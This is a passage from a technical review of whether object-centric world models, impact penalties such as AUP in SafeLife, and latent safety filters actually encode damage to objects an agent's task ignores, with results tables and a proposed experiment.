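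OC-STORM needs very little labelling. A person outlines two to four objects in 6 frames of an Atari game, or in 12 frames for each Hollow Knight boss. Cutie, a pretrained video segmentation network used without further training, tracks those objects through every later frame and outputs a vector of 2,048 numbers for each object. The world model receives these vectors along with the ordinary 64-by-64-pixel image and learns how the objects and the scene change together.

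They trained the agents on 26 Atari games for 100,000 steps each. The table shows average scores, where 0 percent is random play and 100 percent is human play. It separates the 13 games in which the segmentation networks could consistently identify every important object from the other 13.

| Agent | All games | All objects detectable | Other games |
|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | 114.2% | 147.7% | 80.8% |
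| OC-STORM | 134.8% | 186.2% | 83.4% |
| DreamerV3 | 106.6% | 144.0% | 69.2% |
| DreamerV3 with Cutie's objects | 119.4% | 160.8% | 78.0% |

Most of OC-STORM's gain came from games where the segmentation worked. The median over all games rose only from 42.5 to 43.8 percent, and the score in Hero fell from 11,434 to 6,441. In Hollow Knight, OC-STORM earned more reward on average against all six bosses. Its win rate rose from 5 to 48 percent against one boss and from 67 to 100 percent against another, but fell from 70 to 55 percent against a third. These results come from three training runs per boss.

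These results measure how well the agent plays. They fit the idea that reconstruction had lost important objects, but Cutie also receives a much higher-resolution image (420 by 320 pixels in Atari) than the world model does, so some of the gain may come from resolution. DIAMOND, which has no list of objects, had a somewhat higher average score than OC-STORM on the same games, but it needed about 15 times as much computing.

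The user decides how many objects there are and which ones to outline. Zhang and colleagues defend this by comparing it to telling a person the rules of a game, which is reasonable for a game because its important objects are known. In the robot's room, an engineer thinking about the task would outline the robot, the chair in its way and perhaps the door. If nobody outlines a vase, Cutie adds no information about it, and it appears only in the small image, where reconstruction gives it little weight.

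Zhang and colleagues also tried running a segmentation model on Hollow Knight without any outlines. It could roughly tell objects apart but often divided the scene at the wrong scale, so its features were not good enough for control. Some damage also has no object to outline. They found the tunnels in the game Gopher hard to represent as objects, and a hole in a wall or a stain on a rug might well cause the same problem.

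### Better slots and better planning

*Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) combines slots with latent prediction. Its model, C-JEPA, takes its slots from a frozen VideoSAUR encoder. During training, it hides the slots of one or more objects at all but the earliest moment in a short history, and a predictor fills them in from the other objects, the actions and readings of the agent's own position. The predictor also predicts all the slots at later moments.

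This could teach the model how a robot affects a vase. If the vase's slot is hidden while the robot drives into it, the predictor can infer what happened to the vase only from the robot's movements. But if the vase stands still in every recording, the predictor can simply copy its earliest slot. And if VideoSAUR's slots don't capture the vase, hiding slots cannot recover it. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder can limit the system's performance.

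Nam and colleagues tested planning on Push-T. The comparison model, DINO-WM, plans with features for 196 image patches. The other models use slots, and the table shows how their results varied with the predictor.

| Model | Numbers in the input | Success |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, patches | 75,264 | 91.3% |
| Slots with DINO-WM's predictor | 768 | 60.7% |
| Slots with a JEPA predictor | 768 | 76.0% |
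| C-JEPA, which also hides slots | 768 | 88.7% |

C-JEPA came close to DINO-WM's performance with about 1 percent of the input and planned more than eight times as fast. Success fell by about 31 percentage points when the latent was only divided into slots, before Nam and colleagues also changed the predictor.

Nazirjonov and colleagues later found that better slots also raise success. When they replaced VideoSAUR with SlotContrast and used newer image features, their model succeeded in 84.7 percent of trials without hiding any slots or receiving readings of the agent's position, compared with 74.7 percent for VideoSAUR's slots. C-JEPA's full method scored 85.3 percent in their rerun. Hiding slots helped only the weaker encoder, and only when the model also received the position readings. The researchers suspect that the model used the readings as a shortcut instead of learning how the objects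 interact.

They also saved SlotContrast at several stages of its training and built a world model on each version. On Push-T, planning success correlated with slot quality (0.96 for FG-ARI and 0.94 for mBO), though the gains levelled off once the slots were good. Other qualities of the encoder probably improved during training too, so the correlation does not prove that separating the objects caused the better planning. These trials also do not involve anything like the vase, because the task requires every main object in the scene.

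*When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning* (Ferraro, Nakano et al., 2025) found that good reconstruction did not lead to good control. Its model, DLPWM, uses particles like those in LPWM and learns without labels. The paper compared DLPWM with DreamerV3 on lifting a cube with a robot arm, using LPIPS, a measure of visual difference where lower is better. DLPWM's reconstructions scored 0.038 and DreamerV3's 0.050, and both models scored 0.08 when predicting 15 steps ahead. Yet the agents that learned from DLPWM earned less reward than DreamerV3. They learned to reach the cube but struggled to grasp and lift it.

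The results for LPWM are more mixed. Daniel and colleagues used it to imitate recorded demonstrations in which a robot pushes cubes to their goals. With one cube, it succeeded in 92.7 percent of trials, close to the best competing method's 94.8 percent. With three cubes, it succeeded in 62.1 percent, compared with 89.4 percent for the competing method, though that method trained a separate policy for each task. In a scene with drawers and buttons, LPWM beat the other methods on two tasks and failed on the two longest.

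STICA, an object-centric agent by Nishimoto and Matsubara, is also aimed at control. Nam and colleagues place it among designs specific to reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues took a different approach with Dyn-O and report more accurate predictions than DreamerV3 in seven video games. Nazirjonov and colleagues point out that Dyn-O's tests on unfamiliar game levels measured how the predicted frames looked, not how well an agent could play or plan with them.

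### When an object changes but keeps its slot

A slot for the vase is useful to an impact penalty only if the slot changes when the vase breaks. Zhang and colleagues ran a small test of what Cutie's vectors contain. They trained a decoder on 10,000 frames of the Atari game Boxing to redraw the screen from the vectors for the two boxers, then checked it on another 1,000 frames. The redrawn screens showed where the boxers were and what state they were in. This is direct evidence that a vector can hold an object's state, but they report only sample images, without a score, and the boxers are large and move constantly.

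Zhang and colleagues' experiment on missing objects shows how a state can get lost. They removed objects from the annotations one at a time and trained agents on the object vectors alone, without the image. Removing the object the player controls greatly reduced performance, and tracking more objects generally helped. But in Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall, including the wall could make the agent worse. Cutie tracks the wall as one object, and the researchers believe the wall's vector changes too little when a single brick disappears.

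If an engineer outlines a shelf of ornaments as one object, its vector may hardly change when one ornament breaks, and a single vase's vector may hardly change when its rim chips. The latent would then represent the object but omit the part of its state that matters.

A complete break might be easier to notice. Cutie can lose track of an object that looks very different from the outlined examples. For instance, it lost boxers who were punching when the outlines showed them standing. OC-STORM replaces a lost object's vector with zeros, so if Cutie failed to recognise the shards as the vase, a distance penalty would register a large change. But the same would happen if the robot briefly blocked the camera's view of the vase.

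DLPWM's latents show a related kind of false alarm. Ferraro and colleagues examined 39 moments when the robot arm first touched an object and found that the latents for the object's position, size and appearance began to shift up to ten frames earlier, when the arm was only close. They suspect that this shift interfered with the policy during grasping, but they did not test this by removing the shift, and they trained only two copies of each model.

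Because of such shifts, an impact penalty would apply even when the robot passed near the vase without touching it. This might keep the robot at a safe distance, but it would also penalise careful work close to fragile things.

Dyn-O raises a different difficulty because it can divide each slot into static features, such as texture, and dynamic features, such as position. Its training pushes an object's static features to stay the same over time. Breaking a vase changes its shape and appearance, which normally stay constant, so a penalty calculated from the static features could miss the break. The dynamic features would have to record it, and the model may not learn to encode it there if the training recordings contain only whole vases.

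Nazirjonov and colleagues found that slot-based planning kept working well when they changed how objects looked, while LeWorldModel's success collapsed. When they changed an object's shape, every model failed. Robustness to appearance helps with the task, but if it arises because the slots barely change when an object's colour does, a penalty based on those slots could miss a scorch mark on a table. The test measured task success, so it doesn't show how far the slots moved.

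A penalty also has to compare the right slots. In the original slot attention, the order of the slots is random, so the vase might be in slot 3 before the robot moves and in slot 5 afterwards. Subtracting the latents slot by slot would show a large change even if nothing had happened. An engineer can pair up the slots so that the total distance between them is as small as possible, or use an encoder such as SlotContrast, which makes this unnecessary. Once the slots match, a change in the vase's slot can count as much as a change in the sofa's, which is an advantage over pixel error.

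Pairing becomes harder when one vase breaks into eight shards. The shards might stay together in the vase's slot, occupy several spare slots or merge into the floor's slot, and each outcome would give a different penalty. These studies do not show which is most likely, because their robot tasks involve pushing, lifting and rearranging objects that stay whole.

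## Tests with impact penalties and safety filters

Most of the studies so far measured what an encoder keeps but did not run an impact penalty on its output. A few experiments come closer to doing this. Turner and colleagues ran AUP with a learned auxiliary reward in SafeLife, and studies of safety filters have measured the harm a robot does when its latent representation omits something.

### Green cells in SafeLife

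Wainwright and Eckersley introduced the game in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). It builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid come alive, survive or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. These rules don't change cells next to the agent, so the agent can disrupt a moving pattern just by walking up to it. The agent can also create or destroy a cell next to it. The reward depends on grey or red cells and never on green ones, so the green cells serve the same role as the vase.

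Turner and colleagues scored side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with how they would have ended up if the agent had never interfered. Disturbing one green pattern adds about 4 points to the side-effect score. After the encoder had learned from its 100,000 random steps, a second network spent a million steps learning Q-values for the encoder's single output number. The agent then spent 3.9 million steps learning its task with the AUP penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The table compares this agent with one trained with the same algorithm, PPO, but without a penalty.

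| Task | Source of reward | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | Grey cells in marked areas | 27.8% | Higher |
| append-still | The same, with more green cells around | 63% | Lower |
| append-spawn | The same, with yellow cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| prune-still-easy | Removing red cells | About 75% | About equal |

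The first figure may be optimistic. When Turner and colleagues varied AUP's settings on append-still-easy, the agent with the default settings still caused just over half the side effects of the unpenalised agent. Those runs used three sets of levels instead of four and averaged results over the last 100 episodes, which may explain part of the gap. Results also varied with the randomly generated levels. Each set had eight levels, which Turner and colleagues used for both training and testing.

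They also tried a simpler penalty, which counts roughly how many cells differ from the start of the episode. It is computed from the grid itself, so it can't leave out a green cell. On prune-still-easy and append-still, it prevented more side effects than AUP, but its agent earned less reward. Nothing in those two tasks changes by itself, so the count is close to the side-effect score. On append-spawn, where yellow cells keep appearing, the agent wandered and usually earned no reward. *SafeLife 1.0* describes a related failure, in which a penalty on change gave the agent an incentive to destroy newly grown yellow patterns, because this brought the grid closer to its starting state. A penalty can therefore do badly even when it is computed from complete information about what is at risk.

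### What the one number might track

To test whether the trained encoder mattered, Turner and colleagues replaced it with a random one. They shrank the screen, gave each remaining pixel a random weight and used the weighted sum as the auxiliary reward. On prune-still-easy, the resulting agent did no better than the unpenalised one. On append-still-easy, it had as many side effects as an unpenalised agent trained with a different algorithm, and on append-still, it did slightly worse than ordinary AUP.

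The paper contradicts itself about the random version's results on append-spawn. It says in one sentence that this version does extremely poorly, and in another that it matches AUP's reward and removes 48 percent of the unpenalised agent's side effects. The discussion repeats the second claim. AUP with its trained encoder removed 61 percent, so if the second claim is right, a random sum of pixels gave most of the same protection on this task, and what the encoder had learned made a fairly small difference.

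A test with longer latents also gives little support to the idea that the encoder's knowledge of the scene protected the green cells. Turner and colleagues tried latents of 1, 4, 16 and 64 numbers, and trained the agents on 8, 16 or 32 levels or on a new level in every episode. When the latent had more than one number, the auxiliary reward was a randomly weighted sum of them. Every version of AUP had fewer side effects than the unpenalised agent. But in most of these training setups, longer latents led to more side effects, even though they could hold more information about the green cells.

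Turner and colleagues' explanation is that rewards from longer latents are harder to learn, which leaves the Q-values inaccurate. They do report harder learning, but a reviewer of their paper pointed out that the experiment can't separate the effect of a longer latent from that of a badly trained Q-function. A longer latent did look promising when every episode used a new level. In that setting, a latent of 16 numbers greatly reduced side effects without reducing reward. With a latent of only one number, reward fell as the number of levels grew, and the researchers suspect that one number can't describe that many levels.

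The Q-network's input also matters, because a Q-function that takes the full state as input can respond to damage that the latent omits. In the published training procedure, the encoder supplies only the reward, and the Q-network receives the state. An appendix mentions both shrunken game screens and the game's internal grid as inputs to learning, but doesn't make clear which the auxiliary Q-network received. Either would have given it far more than one number. The internal grid would have included every green cell directly, while the shrunken screens would have shown only brightness, because the team had removed the colour, so green cells may have been hard to tell from yellow ones.

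The paper reports no probe for green cells. In an online discussion of Turner and colleagues' work, a reader objected that the autoencoder would probably miss small but important changes, such as the death of one person in a crowd. The author replied that he did not understand the autoencoder well enough to make a prediction, except that he expected smaller changes to be harder to detect.

A single number is very unlikely to record which of several green patterns are still intact, but it could record something cruder that they contribute to, such as the average brightness of the screen. The agent's view is 25 by 25 cells, so a 4-cell pattern makes up 0.64 percent of it. If each live cell has a brightness of 1 and the auxiliary reward is the average brightness, destroying the pattern lowers that reward by 0.0064 per step. The Q-value sums later rewards with a discount factor of 0.97, so a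 lasting drop counts up to 33 times over and the Q-value could fall by about 0.21. It would fall by less if the agent could create new cells in the same place. A penalty based on brightness would give green cells some protection, but it would protect yellow and red cells just as much. That might be enough in SafeLife, but it wouldn't protect a vase whose pieces are as bright as the vase was.

The encoder could also have ignored the green cells. As in the example with the shards, destroying a pattern may change what else the agent can bring about later, and the Q-values may reflect that. Turner and colleagues also suggest that the penalty may have happened to guide learning. The penalised agent learned some tasks faster, and on append-spawn its episodes were a third shorter, which left less time to disturb anything. Shorter episodes can't be the whole explanation, because on append-still the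 penalised agent's episodes were much longer (about 780 steps against 472) and it still had fewer side effects.

The reduction in side effects is real but compatible with all of these explanations. In the same discussion of the work by Turner and colleagues, a reader proposed a simpler penalty that would help distinguish them. It would compare the encoder's output after an action with its output after doing nothing, without using any Q-values. If that penalty still protected the green cells, the latent itself would have to encode the damage. The reader doubted that it would work, because effects in SafeLife take time to unfold.

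### A block that only the camera shows

The maze experiment in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* includes the check that the SafeLife study lacks. A planner steers a ball through a U-shaped maze to a goal. The ball's position and speed come from its own sensors, but a block in one of the maze's seven open squares appears only in the 64-by-64-pixel camera image. A safety filter checks each action, which consists of five pushes, and brakes the ball if it rejects the action. The researchers labelled an action a hazard if the action or the braking after it made the ball touch a wall or the block.

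The researchers compared filters on three latents:

- The planner's latent has 192 numbers. It comes from the world model of Toso and colleagues, which learns by predicting latents and inferring actions, and its training used no safety labels.
- The jointly trained latent comes from the same kind of model, with an added loss for predicting whether an action is a hazard.
- The safety latent has 20 numbers and comes from a separate encoder, which reads the same input and learns only from the safety labels and the braking time.

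They then built 600 pairs of scenes. Within each pair, the ball, goal and action are the same, and only the block's position differs. The action is hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. A filter separates the pair if it rejects the action in the hazardous scene and accepts it in the safe one.

The study also introduces a measure called overlap for data without matched scenes. Two recorded images almost never produce exactly the same latent, so the researchers sorted similar latents into 100 groups and similar actions into 9. Each pairing of a latent group with an action group is a cell. Overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains at least one hazard.

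In an invented example with three cells, the first has 50 safe actions and no hazards, the second has 30 safe actions and 1 hazard, and the third has 20 safe actions and 40 hazards. The second and third cells contain half of the safe actions, so the overlap is 0.5. To accept no hazards, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse everything in those two cells, including half of the safe actions. The study proves that the overlap is always the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter can refuse while accepting none of the recorded hazards.

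Filters in practice can make finer decisions than this. For everything in the table except the overlap, the researchers trained a small classifier on each latent. They set its threshold by conformal calibration, which uses the scores of held-out hazards to limit how often the filter accepts a new hazard, in this case to 2 percent.

| | Planner's latent | Jointly trained latent | Safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
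| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Scene pairs separated | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |

The filter on the planner's latent did not separate any of the 600 pairs. It rejected the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. The block was in the encoder's input images, so the encoder must have dropped it. Inferring actions did not help the encoder keep the block, perhaps because the ball's own sensors already reveal most of what the pushes did.

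The overall rate of accepted hazards doesn't show this, because all three filters accept about 2 percent, as they were calibrated to do. But the first filter accepted 15.3 percent of the hazards that the block caused. It could recognise many of the other hazards from the ball's position, since the walls never move. Similarly, an impact penalty that never responded to a broken vase could still look good in a test that averages over many kinds of damage.

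The small benefit from joint training is more surprising, because the labels gave the model a direct signal that the block mattered, and its latent still separated only one pair in ten. Some of the gap between it and the separate encoder may come from architecture as well as training loss, since the encoder is a convolutional network and the world model uses a transformer that reads the image in patches of 8 by 8 pixels. The first two latents also come from one training run each, and the researchers tried only one weight for the added loss.

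The overlap depends on how finely one divides the latents. With 50 groups, it was 0.97–1.00 for the planner's latent, 1.00 for the jointly trained latent, and 0.52–0.54 for the safety latent. With 200 groups, it fell to 0.84–0.86, 0.78–0.81, and 0.37, respectively. The safety latent had by far the lowest overlap both times, so the measure is more useful for comparing latents than for judging a single one.

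The share of safe actions refused is also an imperfect guide to what a latent contains. A classifier that received the true positions of the ball and the block refused 25.9 percent of safe actions, more than the classifier on the safety latent did. It had all the relevant information, so the classifier itself or its training must have limited its performance. When the researchers let 20 percent of hazards through, each of the three filters refused only about 4 percent of safe actions. The scene pairs are better evidence about the block, because the scenes in each pair differ only in the block.

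The researchers then ran the planner with each filter for 150 episodes. The goal was reachable in 109 of these, and the first two rows of the table cover those episodes.

| | No filter | Planner's latent | Jointly trained latent | Safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 72% | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Stopped short | 0% | 61% | 68% | 22% |
| Hit the block | 11% | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| Hit a wall | 37% | 1% | 0% | 6% |

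Even the filter on the planner's latent cut collisions with the block from 11 to 3 percent, but it braked so often that the ball rarely moved far. A low collision rate therefore doesn't show that the latent contains information about the block. These results come from one maze and one world model, and the 2 percent limit applies to the random actions in the recordings, which differ from the actions a planner proposes.

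### Hidden heat and hidden rice

In the maze, a second encoder could recover the block because the image showed it. Kim and colleagues, who described the estimation gap, tested what happens when the image does not show the danger. In their first task, a robot arm holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and must lift it before the wax exceeds 72 degrees. They used 180 recordings to train one Dreamer world model on colour images alone and another on colour and infrared images. For each model, they also trained a filter and a policy for getting out of danger. In 20 trials, the infrared version lifted the pan every time, while the colour-only version left it on the hotplate in 85 percent of trials.

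They also probed the latents. The probe on the colour images was right 87 percent of the time, but its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe images, was only 63 percent, where guessing gives 50. By another measure, the colour images removed 22 percent of the uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot, compared with 80 percent for the infrared images.

A third model received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared images too. The probe removed just 15 percent of the uncertainty about the heat from its latent, no more than before. Yet this robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though earlier than the robot with the infrared camera and at less consistent temperatures. Kim and colleagues suggest that the extra training target trained the model to treat lifting a pan as safer than leaving it, even though the model couldn't detect how hot the wax was.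 They add that their experiments can't separate the effect of a better latent from that of better predictions.

The robot behaves safely here even though a probe cannot detect the danger in its latent. This makes the SafeLife result harder to interpret, because an agent that leaves green cells alone may also have learned a cautious habit.

In the second task, an opaque bottle is either empty or full of rice. A camera can show a spill, but it can't show beforehand whether the bottle is full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the model with only a camera gave a spill probability below 0.2 for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. With a touch sensor added, the model did so only once.

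Kim and colleagues then set each filter's threshold to allow about 12 percent of spills. With a full bottle, each robot poured in 14 percent of trials. With an empty bottle, where tilting is harmless, the robot with the touch sensor tilted it in 60 percent of trials and the one with only a camera did so in 18 percent. As in the maze, the filter with less information had to refuse more harmless actions to match the other's safety.

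An impact penalty could fail in the same way even though the latent represents spilt rice well. A planner calculates the penalty from predicted latents before the robot moves. If the model fails to predict a spill, the planner adds no penalty for it, and the penalty for the real spill comes too late to change the action.

### Preferences inferred from the room

Filters and penalties both try to stop a robot from doing harm that its task doesn't account for. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, instead infer what people care about from the present state of the world. If a vase stands intact in a room that people use every day, they have probably been careful not to knock it over.

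Their method, Deep RLSP, treats what people want as a reward r(s) = θᵀφ(s). Here φ(s) is a list of features that a variational autoencoder computes from the state s, and θ is a list of weights, one for each feature. The program starts with random weights and improves them by repeating these steps:

1. It simulates backwards from the observed state, to find out what a person might have done to reach it.
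2. It takes the earliest state from step 1 and simulates forwards, as a person with the current weights would act.
3. It adds up the features along both simulations and raises the weights of those that are more common in the backward one.

Suppose the current weights imply that people want the vase broken. The vase then breaks in the forward simulation but not in the backward one, which has to end in a room with an intact vase. Step 3 therefore raises the reward for an intact vase.

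This works only if the autoencoder gives an intact vase different features from a broken one. Otherwise the two rooms get the same reward, whatever the value of θ. Training the features on the inferred preferences wouldn't solve this. Lindner and colleagues explain that one observed state contains too little information to find the right features, and that the program might end up rewarding only that exact state.

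They mention avoiding side effects as a possible use of the method, but their experiments do not test this with learned features. In small gridworlds, one of which has a vase, they supplied the features by hand because they did not expect self-supervised learning to find the ones that mattered. They used learned features for simulated bodies. From 50 observed states of a running cheetah, the method produced a policy that scored 6,078, compared with 13,236 for an agent trained on the true reward. It also learned to balance the cheetah on its front leg from a single observed state.

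The training data in these experiments contained hardly any examples of a balanced pendulum, because a simulated pendulum that moves at random falls over almost at once. As a result, the model for simulating backwards did not learn to model the balanced state. Lindner and colleagues added recordings from an expert that keeps the pendulum upright. They could do this because they knew which state mattered, but nobody can list in advance every state that a side effect might destroy.

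### From safety filters to impact penalties

The argument from fibers applies to both filters and penalties, since neither can tell apart two states that give it the same input. The remedy that worked best in the maze, a separate encoder, would be much harder to use with impact penalties. That encoder kept information about the block because its training labels marked every collision with the block as a hazard. Those labels were easy to get because a simulator reported each contact, and about 17 percent of the recorded actions were hazards. For the vase, someone would have to collect and label examples of breakages, which is the work an impact penalty is meant to spare designers. Those labels would also do little to make the encoder keep information about a second fragile object whose damage nobody had labelled.

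The same applies to conformal calibration, which needs held-out examples of the harm. Even with such examples, the guarantee covers only the average over all labelled hazards, which is how 15 percent of the block hazards got through.

The scene pairs carry over better, because an engineer can use them for testing without training on them. The engineer could photograph or render the same room with, for example, a vase intact and broken or a rug clean and stained, and compute the penalty for each version. In the maze, moving the block changed the separate safety latent by a median of 88 percent of the typical distance between different scenes, compared with about 1 percent for the jointly trained latent. A distance penalty on the safety latent would therefore have detected the move. The test covers only the damage the engineer thought of, but if the penalty responded to twenty unrelated kinds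 of damage that played no part in the training, the engineer could reasonably expect it to respond to some others.

Besides responding to the moved block, an impact penalty has to stay low for changes that nobody minds. The scene pairs test only whether the latent distinguishes two positions of the block. The engineer would need a second set of pairs in which only the daylight or the time on the clock differs, and would then compare the two sets of penalties.

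*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) suggests a method between labelling every harm and relying on random goals. Designers would train an agent first to handle vases, then to clean, and then to make things with the factory's equipment. They would keep the Q-functions from these tasks as auxiliary goals and give the agent a more ambitious task. AUP would then penalize anything that changes the agent's ability to handle vases, including kinds of damage nobody had listed.

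This could also help with the encoder, because an agent can't learn to handle vases well unless its network represents them. The network would have to learn from the images, not from a frozen latent that already omits the vase. Designers would also still have to choose the activities, and the family photograph on the low shelf may not be involved in any of them. Turner offers the idea as speculation and did not test it.

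### The experiment that seems to be missing

A brief search of preprints found no study that probed a world model for a side-effect variable and then ran an impact penalty on the same latent, though the search was too limited to rule one out. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, lists tests of impact measures in simplified worlds with imperfect models as work still to be done. It also raises the question of how an impact measure behaves when it differs from the true one, as it would if the penalty's encoder left out the vase.

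SafeLife would suit such a study because the game records the colour of every cell, so a probe would need no extra labelling. Researchers could train one encoder on ordinary screens and another on screens with the green cells painted out, use a probe to confirm that the second encoder's latent contains no information about those cells, and then train an AUP agent with each encoder. They would have to run both agents twice, once with a Q-network that reads the full grid and once with a Q-network that reads only the latent. If side effects fell just as much with the green cells painted out, the protection in the 2020 experiments probably came from the Q-network's direct access to the grid or from general caution. A robot whose Q-network reads only a latent would not have that direct access.
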